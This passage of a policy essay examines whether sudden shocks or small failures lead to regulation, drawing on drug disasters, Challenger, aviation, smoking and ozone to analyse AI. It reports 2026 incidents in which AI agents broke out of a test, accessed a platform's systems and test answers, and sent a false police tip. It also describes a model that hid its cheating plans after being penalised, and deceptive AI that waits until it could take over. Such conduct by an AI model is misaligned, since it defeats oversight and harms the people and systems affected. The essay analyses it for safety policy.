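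A shock therefore seems to prompt the most action when organised groups want a particular change and the event's meaning is hard to dispute. A shock can be sudden without meeting either condition.

### Two drug disasters

In 1937 an American company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No rule required the company to test it for safety. Officials could seize it largely because the label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it didn't. Eight months later, in June 1938, President Roosevelt signed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

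Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Very few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data. It was closer to a near miss for the United States, but Congress passed a new drug law within three months of the *Washington Post*'s July 1962 story about Kelsey.

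Both disasters revived existing bills. Reformers had been trying to replace the old drug law since 1933, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. This partly supports the pessimists, since years of preparation had not been enough without a disaster.

The 1962 law also shows that a remedy may only loosely fit the event that prompted it. Its main new requirement was that companies prove their drugs worked. But thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had blocked it under the 1938 law. The new law did tighten control over drug trials, through which some American women had received thalidomide, but much of the law came from plans Kefauver already had.

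### Little response, or the wrong one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, doubt that a large shock would make the world respond sensibly. Their main example in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) is the COVID-19 pandemic. Biosecurity experts were already worried about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. The pandemic then killed millions of people, and researchers could not rule out that it had started with a laboratory leak.

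Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest experiments. A ban would have done little harm, since few researchers do such work and, in their view, its benefits have been negligible. In August 2025 the research was still going on worldwide with few restrictions, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the pandemic may even have made reform harder by turning laboratory safety into a partisan issue.

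But governments did respond to the pandemic on an enormous scale, including with vaccines and income support. They dealt with the disease and its immediate effects but did much less about laboratory leaks, one of its possible causes. If investigators had proved that the virus came from a laboratory, the politics might have been very different. The pandemic is better evidence that a shock fails to produce prevention when its cause is unsettled than that shocks fail in general.

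Their other example is the invasion of Iraq. The terrorists who attacked the United States on September 11, 2001 were based mainly in Afghanistan, but eighteen months later the US invaded Iraq, whose government was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some American officials had wanted to remove that government for years, and the attacks gave them an excuse. The US also responded to the actual danger by invading Afghanistan and creating a new airport security agency within weeks.

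Yudkowsky and Soares think this pattern could be useful as well as dangerous. They expect any survivable AI disaster to involve a fairly crude system, since a superintelligent one would leave no chance to recover. After such a disaster, companies could argue that the remedy is more capable AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might ask permission to rush ahead with AI that defends against pandemics. But politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use the same disaster to pass their ban, if they had prepared for it.

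### The disasters people remember

Famous examples make shocks look more effective than they are, because people often remember a disaster for the law that followed. Suppose five out of 100 alarming accidents lead to major laws. A historian who studies only the five laws will find an accident behind each one and may conclude that accidents produce reform, even though the other 95 accidents led to no major law.

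For example, the chemical in the 1937 medicine got into children's medicines again in Haiti in the 1990s and in The Gambia in 2022, and killed dozens of children each time. These poisonings also had consequences, but accounts of how drug regulation began rarely mention them.

Some famous shocks have not led to prompt action. In 2012, a gunman murdered twenty children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The event was sudden and horrifying, the cause of the deaths was clear, and gun-control groups had bills ready, but the Senate rejected wider background checks four months later. Congress passed a more modest gun law in 2022, after another school massacre.

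The AI incidents of 2026 avoid some of this bias because their outcomes are not yet known and so can't be the reason for choosing them.

### Agents that broke out of a test

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had gone beyond the limits of an internal cybersecurity test. According to the news site Nairametrics, they broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, and accessed answers to the test. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that it involved hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

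In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case in which one of its Claude models had reached outside systems during a security test, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Google and OpenAI also disclosed unauthorised activity by their models, and OpenAI's models had targeted American and Australian government websites. In October, Anthropic described other unintended behaviour during internal tests. One Claude agent had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

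### Bills within two days

Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

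The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, also had sponsors from both parties and would require independent audits of leading developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The speed of these proposals fits Kingdon's account. The audit bill came from a broader draft that its sponsors had published in June, before the disclosure. Senator Mark Warner had also already proposed that the National Security Agency test powerful models before release. He later said the disclosure showed why such testing was needed, as IBTimes UK reports in *US Lawmakers Push AI 'Kill Switch' After Horrifying 'Rogue' ChatGPT Incident*.

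The incident also changed what some lawmakers asked for. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the audit bill to include language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

But the Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident that prompted it. The bill excludes structured testing from its definition of a covered incident, and it applies to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Like the 1962 drug law, the bill could pass because of an event it does little to prevent. Its sponsors could still rewrite the definition.

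### Pauses and pledges

Public alarm grew in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a widely read thread, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve AI more slowly. He promised to give outside evaluators access from inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise that day. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitments.

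OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. Three days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Both decisions put the company at a disadvantage in competing for customers. But *The New York Times* reported the next day that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of tests to keep releases on schedule.

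AI companies that agree to slow down without a law authorizing it also risk being sued. Lau and colleagues describe a proposed class action in which four paying subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by making such an agreement. The claim may fail. A company that slows down alone, however, may lose ground to its rivals.

On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He set out principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast companies use AI to build more advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his view that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable".

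### Washington and Beijing

On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for Congress to act before the midterm elections on 3 November was "essentially shut". Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

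Senate Republicans also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, one of them a separate proposal from Senator John Kennedy to require an emergency off switch. Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's argument that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He proposed a committee to study the risks, and Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. Because one objection was enough to stop the bill that day, the outcome is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for it.

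On 14 September, President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". On 29 September, he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord. It commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents the next day. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the accord as unenforceable because companies could decide they were no longer morally bound by it. Josh Hawley wanted companies to pay for harm caused by their AI agents, as manufacturers do for faulty products. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

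Self-policing can be useful. The inspection body that the nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island has a good reputation, but it works alongside a federal regulator that can shut down a reactor. No regulator with comparable power backs the AI accord.

In late September, the US and China also announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI.

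This was more cooperation than one might expect from two rivals, though so far it consists mostly of promises to talk. It is unclear how much of it resulted from the incidents.

### What had become law by December

The table sorts the main American responses and the agreement with China by how binding they are. It gives the status of each in early December 2026, or at the latest report before then.

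| Type of response | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal** | AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee |
| **Proposal** | FRONTIER Act | One of its authors was rewriting it |
| **Proposal** | American AI Security Act, requiring government tests before release | Introduced on 10 November and sent to committees |
| **Voluntary pledge** | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Announced on 12 September |
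| **Voluntary pledge** | White House accord | Signed on 29 September |
| **Diplomatic agreement** | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced on 25–26 September |
| **State law** | California's rules for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors | Signed on 9 September |
| **Federal law** | Rules on how new data centres get their electricity | Signed on 3 December |

Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI in the four and a half months since the July disclosure. California had acted, but its legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the incidents can at most have helped them pass.

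The elections changed the prospects for legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI and data centres, so the result doesn't show how many voters were worried about rogue agents and how many about a data centre near their home.

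The audit bill's future depends partly on whether Congress agrees how far it should override state law. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reporting. The Democrat Lori Trahan now wants it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Congress had a similar argument about oil spill law for years before the Exxon Valdez spill.

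It is too early to call the response a failure. The 1962 drug law passed less than three months after the news story, but the 1938 law took eight months and the Oil Pollution Act seventeen. At the pace of the oil law, Congress would act on the July incident in December 2027. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* predicts that legislation will be hard to pass in the new Congress, because the process is slow and Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. AI capabilities could also change far more during a seventeen-month delay than oil tankers did.

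### How good a warning was it?

The July incident does well on most of the LessWrong essay's eight criteria for an effective warning. It was sudden, came before any catastrophe, and surprised even OpenAI, the company responsible. OpenAI said its own models had done it, so nobody had to argue for months about whether AI was to blame. Advocates also had proposals ready.

It made much less of an impression, because nobody died and most voters had probably never heard of Hugging Face. Harm to a recognisable person may do more to prompt action. On 10 September, California's governor signed Adam's Law, which requires the operators of companion chatbots to have crisis protocols, parental controls and outside child-safety audits. The name presumably refers to Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide in 2025.

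The incidents caused some backlash, though how much is hard to measure. Several politicians called for a ban on superintelligence, but many other leaders wanted safer development at close to the current speed.

The response was large for an event with no deaths. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares had described the reaction to earlier warnings as a "collective shrug". A year later, companies were pausing training and the American and Chinese governments were discussing how to tell each other about accidents. This change weakens the view that only a disaster with many victims could prompt action.

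The shortage of binding rules had less to do with a lack of attention than with political opposition and timing. The president opposed new regulation, one senator could block a faster route to passage, and the House was about to leave for the elections. AI also resembles nuclear power in Birkland's comparison, with a rich industry on one side, organised critics on the other, and no agreement on what the accident meant. Visibility alone did not overcome this opposition, though more visible incidents might overcome some of it.

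### Rogue agents, jobs and electricity bills

These incidents are an imperfect test of the argument about slow transitions, partly because AI was advancing quickly at the time. Each disclosure came within weeks of the last, which kept the subject in the news until the elections. In a forty-year transition, similar incidents might come years apart, and each would have to revive public attention. But Congress would have more time to finish a bill before the technology changed.

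They also involved misbehaving systems rather than people losing their place in the economy, and neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act is about jobs.

Warner proposed a fund for retraining and other support for workers, with money linked to AI data centres, and he and the Republican Mike Rounds backed a commission on how Congress could help workers adapt. In California, the governor signed a law on 30 September that stops employers from leaving decisions about discipline and firing to AI alone, but he vetoed a bill that would have limited displacement itself by restricting the replacement of mental health workers with AI. The vetoed bill might have had other faults, but the two decisions fit the pessimists' view that gradual displacement is harder to legislate against.

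The new federal law on data centres, however, suggests that governments can act without a visible shock. New data centres will need a plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they create, or to build their own power supply, according to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026). No single accident had caused the problem. Voters were worried about rising electricity bills, which arrive regularly and state an exact amount, and candidates from both parties had campaigned on the issue, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

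So Congress passed binding rules on a harm that had built up gradually, while the bills inspired by a sudden incident stayed in committee. The comparison is not quite fair, because those rules were part of a larger law that made energy projects easier to build and that the technology industry welcomed. Laws that slow the replacement of workers would get less support from that industry.

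## Do small failures teach, or do people get used to them?

Even when Congress doesn't respond to an AI failure, engineers, managers and regulators can find out what went wrong and change the system. The optimists rely on them to do so. They expect weak AI systems to fail in small ways first and, like Wildavsky, expect people to learn from small errors. But people who come through a failure unharmed may instead conclude that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

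### Small losses

In *Learning Through Failure* (1992), the organisational researcher Sim Sitkin argued that organisations need a supply of small losses. Success makes people complacent, so they repeat what worked and stop looking for problems. A large failure gets their attention but also makes them defensive, whereas a small one can show that something is wrong without threatening anybody's career.

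Sitkin didn't think every small failure was useful. Psych Safety, a guide to research on how people speak up at work, lists his five conditions for an "intelligent" failure:

- It results from a thoughtfully planned action.
- The outcome was genuinely uncertain beforehand.
- The loss is modest.
- People respond to it quickly.
- They know the field well enough to learn from the result.

An insurer could meet all five. Suppose it lets software settle 200 small claims in a month, has clerks check every decision, and finds that the software underpays customers who filled in their forms by hand. The firm can correct the fault before the next month's claims. If it had given the software all its claims and waited for complaints, the fault might have lasted for years. A slow transition leaves time for careful trials, but managers still have to run them. Rita McGrath, who writes about management,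 complains that quality programmes such as Six Sigma encourage executives to treat any failure as intolerable.

### Rockets and airliners

Space launches are a good test of whether organisations learn, because a failed launch is hard to hide. Madsen and Desai (2010) compared how much launch organisations improved after failures and after successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 (about one in eleven) failed. In their statistical model, an organisation's past failures lowered the odds that its next launch would fail, while past successes brought no similar gain. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes.

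Even an annual retention rate of 89% could be a problem in a slow transition, where similar failures might come years apart. If that rate held, an organisation would retain about 56% of a lesson after five years and 31% after ten.

Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learn little from near misses and small failures, which are what a slow transition is supposed to provide. This is compatible with Sitkin's work, which described what organisations could learn if they made the effort. In *Learning From Failed Attempts*, Morgan reports that Madsen himself recommends learning from smaller, cheaper mistakes.

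Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and less serious incidents at American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. They found that failures with varied causes led to lower accident rates afterward than failures with similar causes did, perhaps because varied causes made it harder to settle for a simple explanation such as pilot error. The benefit appeared mainly at specialist airlines. Airlines with a broader business learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology.

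If the same is true of AI, the number of small failures matters less than their variety. Hospitals that all used the same model might see the same mistake hundreds of times and learn little after the first few.

Both studies may exaggerate how much organisations learn. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, say both studies use statistical methods similar to one that can find learning where none exists. They simulated sets of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. The standard method, which predicts failure from the running totals of past successes and past failures, produced statistically significant results about half the time or more. A sound test would do so about 5% of the time.

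Suppose someone groups a company's launches by how many failures came before them. A new group starts after each failure, so every completed group is a run of successes that ends in one failure. The failure therefore always comes when the group's count of successes is highest. This method makes it look as if successes cause failures and failures make later launches safer, even if chance alone decided every launch.

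Bennett and Snyder also examined about 112,000 American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. With the standard method, hospitals appeared to learn from patients' deaths, but the same method produced an effect about twice as large from random data. With a safer method, they found no direct evidence of learning. When a patient died within a day of surgery, the hospital's next patient was, if anything, more likely to die too. They also found no benefit from deaths up to ten operations earlier, which they checked because one operation may be too soon to expect an improvement.

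Bennett and Snyder stress that they haven't refuted the earlier studies, which differ in their details. They also cite fieldwork by Amy Edmondson that gives a reason to expect little learning from small failures. Executives usually told her that 2% to 5% of their organisations' failures deserved blame, but that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. Staff who expect blame have good reason not to report small failures.

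### When a narrow escape looks like success

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge near misses. In one experiment, participants assessed a manager who had made questionable decisions on a spacecraft project. The decisions were the same for everyone, but some participants read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had succeeded only by luck. They rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and better than the one who failed.

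In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm might wreck its wheels. They all received the same estimate of the risk, but some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Those participants were more willing to drive.

People can learn something about a risk from having survived it, but often not much. If each storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover, the rover would still survive three storms about one time in five.

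In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, published in 2012, Tinsley and Dillon found that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened, and more when the details showed how close it had come to happening. An AI company could truthfully report that its safeguards had stopped an agent from reaching a hospital's records, or that the agent had needed only one more password. The second report would probably worry people more.

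In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can get used to a danger. She studied the case of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In the process she called "normalization of deviance", people see a sign of danger that goes against their own expectations, find a reason to accept it, and then treat it as normal.

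On the shuttle, the sign of danger was damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and there was a second ring behind it. When the damage returned on later flights, they accepted it on similar grounds and widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

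On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting because freezing weather was forecast. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the recommendation. A presidential commission later found that the boosters' O-rings had shown damage after every launch below 61°F but after only four of 21 warmer ones. The engineers had not compiled these figures before the launch.

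Vaughan's account is disturbing because most of these people were following the rules. They investigated the damage, wrote reports and held the required reviews. Getting used to the damage took them little more than four years and 24 successful flights, so it doesn't require a slow transition. Neither does the growing acceptance of armed robots in Ukraine.

NASA redesigned the joints after the Challenger disaster, and they didn't destroy another shuttle. But it still treated a safe landing as evidence that a fault was harmless. When Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during a launch in 2002 and returned safely, NASA investigated only briefly. The following year, foam damaged Columbia's wing and seven more astronauts died. This time, strategy+business reports, investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

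Other launch organisations have repeated old mistakes. Lightning struck Apollo 12 in 1969 without ending the mission. In 1987 an Atlas rocket flew into a thunderstorm and was lost after an electrical discharge changed one word in its guidance program. The Space Review describes around 20 years of "new ways to repeat old failure causes" since then.

### What made aviation learn

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it and United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

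The government responded with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty, and they send the report to NASA, not to the regulator that could punish them. Reporting is compulsory for accidents and serious incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the airlines and the regulator, so its staff can criticise either.

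A review of research by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet identifies opportunity, motivation and ability as the three things that make learning from failure possible. Aviation has all three. Reports and flight recorders give investigators something to study, and airlines want to keep their passengers and licences. Investigators can also usually identify the cause of a failure well enough for it to be corrected. For example, they can examine a broken part and then tell every airline that uses the same part.

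Lawmakers have begun to apply some of this to AI. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the European Union has a similar requirement for the most capable general-purpose models. Neither law creates an equivalent of the safety board. Both laws focus on serious incidents, so an insurer whose software underpaid some customers would probably have nothing to report.

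Aviation's history supports the optimists in one respect, because its system for investigating accidents took decades to develop. The American government began investigating air accidents in 1926, but the safety board became fully independent only in 1975. A forty-year AI transition would leave time to build a similar institution, while a two-year transition would end before investigators had finished their first few reports.

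### Retraining a fault away

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers could learn from failures as aviation did, because developers can't work out why their systems fail. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they contrast AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. Engineers traced the fire to probable causes, including a cabin full of pure oxygen and worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant pipe. NASA later succeeded in six of its seven attempts to land on the Moon.

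Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Developers produce a model through training instead of assembling it from parts they understand, so they have no individual part to check for the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares cite sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases that they link to psychosis and suicide.

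Some evidence suggests that retraining can even hide a fault. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to do so. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out but kept cheating, so anyone who read only its notes would have thought the correction had worked.

Developers can sometimes learn from a fault without understanding everything inside the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people excessively. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed to weaken another signal that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. After the withdrawal, it could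 add one and take testers' doubts more seriously. Similarly, NASA's investigators never established exactly what started the Apollo 1 fire, but engineers still removed flammable materials, redesigned the hatch and stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad.

OpenAI identified the signal that had caused trouble, but had no assurance that the next one would be safe. This made its explanation less useful than finding a broken part would have been, and probably helps explain why sycophancy could return in other forms.

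Companies can also fail to learn from faults that are easy to trace. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's written instructions and promised stricter reviews. In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler, and xAI again blamed faulty instructions. Its engineers could read and delete the instructions both times, so the second failure had more to do with how the company checked its work than with any difficulty in understanding the model.

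It is harder to tell whether companies learned from the incidents of 2026. A company that searches its records after one incident may find others that happened earlier, so Anthropic's report of a fourth case of a Claude model reaching outside systems during a test does not by itself show that the company learned nothing from the first three. To judge whether a correction worked, outsiders would need to know when the company made it and when each incident took place.

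### Could preventing accidents be dangerous?

A small failure might still serve as a warning even if engineers learn nothing from it. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) considers how humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. One possibility is a worldwide ban on research that makes AI more capable, and the paper counts accidents among the most plausible routes to such a ban. It concludes that researchers who prevent accidents may also be removing a reason for the ban.

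They illustrate this with an AI system that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, and nobody halts AI development. Some years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research that led to the second.

Cappelen and colleagues call this lost chance of a ban a "hidden opportunity cost" of safety research. They don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen, because one accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban and preventing it spares the victims. They recommend more work on "accident leveraging", preparing to use an accident or near-accident to build support for a ban. They also say that people who take this seriously may prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards to requiring licences beforehand, since licences would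 prevent more accidents.

Sterri and Skjelbred, replying in the same journal with *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is morally permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. They also doubt that the plan would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a technical glitch, and a very large one might come too late. A deceptive system might cause no accidents until it was strong enough to take over.

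Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs, and they want the losses to come quickly. They write that gradual displacement "risks forestalling mobilisation", because some workers find new jobs, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and isolated workers blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. They therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation at first, and oppose measures that soften its effects.

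This strategy builds on the pessimists' argument and has serious problems, some of which Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge. Mass unemployment could bring an authoritarian government to power, or give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. The campaign would also need some people to speed up automation while others organised its victims, and it could collapse if the victims found out. Sterri and Skjelbred's reasoning about gradual displacement is plausible, but they don't test it by comparing cases of fast and slow job loss.

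Cappelen and colleagues answer that accident leveraging doesn't mean causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in an industry. The Luddites failed, and the paper's closest example of a success is New Jersey's law against drivers pumping their own petrol. They also point out that angry workers in one country have little influence over AI policy in another, and that AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy depends on it. Fast automation might therefore increase support for a ban but make it harder to carry out.

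Both strategies depend on how the public would react, which nobody can predict with much precision. Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people but make an effective ban one percentage point more likely, and that the ban would lower the chance of human extinction by ten points. In a world of 8 billion people, the accident would save 8 million lives on average. But if people got used to AI accidents, so that this one made a ban one point less likely, it would cause 8 million deaths on average, in addition to the 1,000. The research on near misses makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

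The story of the city also depends on nobody reacting when the safety technology stops the attack. If the developer had to report the attempt, governments would get a warning and the city would still be there. The developer's report would have to make clear how close the city had come to destruction, or it might reassure people. Mandatory reporting would keep much of the value of accident leveraging without weakening any safeguards. It wouldn't help with systems that successfully hide their aims, but accidents wouldn't warn people about those systems either.

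### When the system works

A failure mostly teaches people about the thing that failed. Air accident investigators learned about engines, weather and tired pilots, and flying became much safer. Studying how aviation affected people who worked on ocean liners wasn't part of their job. By the end of the 1950s, more passengers crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea, and over the next two decades the regular liner services almost disappeared. Safer aircraft probably sped this up by making more people willing to fly.

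Better AI could displace people in the same way. As long as an insurer's claims software makes frequent mistakes, the insurer needs clerks to check the letters it writes. As engineers correct those mistakes, the insurer has less reason to employ the clerks. Nobody would file an incident report about the lost jobs, because the software would be working as intended.

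## Can societies act on slow change without a crisis?

If a society can act on a slow harm without a crisis, it matters much less whether a slow AI transition produces one. The new rules on data centres' electricity suggest that a society can make a small reform without a crisis. Smoking and damage to the ozone layer are harder tests, because governments had to confront profitable industries over harms that had built up for decades.

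### Forty-five years of evidence on smoking

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Officials could see the rise because doctors wrote a cause on every death certificate, though some suspected that doctors had just become better at diagnosing the disease. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, published the first strong studies linking the disease to cigarettes, but effective restrictions came much later.

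| Year | Step in the United States | Years after the 1950 studies |
|---|---|---|
| **1964** | Surgeon General's report concludes that smoking causes lung cancer in men | 14 |
| **1966** | Warning labels appear on cigarette packets | 16 |
| **1971** | Cigarette advertising on television and radio ends | 21 |
| **1990** | Airlines stop smoking on nearly all domestic flights | 40 |
| **1995** | California bans smoking in most indoor workplaces | 45 |
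| **2009** | Congress lets the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco | 59 |

None of these steps followed a disaster. The 1964 report came from a committee that reviewed existing research, and officials released it on a Saturday, partly to get it into the Sunday newspapers. In effect, the release created a news event about a slow harm. Three years later, regulators ruled that broadcasters who carried cigarette advertisements also had to give time to anti-smoking messages. Cigarette sales fell, and the tobacco companies became more willing to accept an advertising ban, since it would also remove most of those messages.

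Politicians could leave smoking to smokers as long as it looked like a risk they chose for themselves. Research in the 1980s indicated that smoke also harmed people who lived with smokers, which gave non-smokers, already the majority, a reason to object. In 1994, leaked documents showed that one company had privately regarded nicotine as addictive decades earlier. States sued the industry, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

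This history is hard to reconcile with the view that societies act only after a sudden harm, but it isn't very reassuring. The Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed 20 million Americans since the 1964 report. If the response to AI followed the same schedule, a forty-year transition would be 35% complete when the official report came out. It would be just over half complete when the first serious restriction took effect, and the workplace ban would come five years after it ended.

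Laws against smoking were delayed because so many people smoked, including about 42% of American adults in 1965, and because tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the evidence. The gradual build-up of harm had little to do with it. AI will also have many satisfied users and rich companies behind it. But a late law on smoking could still do a lot of good, because people who quit recover some of their health. Workers who have lost their bargaining power may have no similar way to recover it.

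### The convention, the hole and the protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Before anyone had measured such a loss, many Americans stopped buying the spray cans, and the US government banned CFCs in most of them in 1978.

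In March 1985 about twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. They also passed a resolution calling for talks on a binding protocol, to be ready by 1987 if possible. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by around 40%. Maps made from NASA satellite data then showed a "hole" over most of the continent. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

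The ozone hole can't explain the spray-can ban or the convention, because both came before the hole was reported. It might explain why countries later accepted binding cuts. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied this, saying that the negotiators had set the hole aside because nobody yet knew what caused it. The political scientist Karen Litfin argues that it influenced them anyway, by making a remote danger feel real. Both could be right, since the negotiators could have left the hole off the agenda and still thought about it.

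Soon after the protocol was signed, aircraft measurements tied the hole to chlorine from CFCs, which strengthened the agreement. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. So science led governments to negotiate, and the image of the hole probably helped them to go further and faster once talks had begun.

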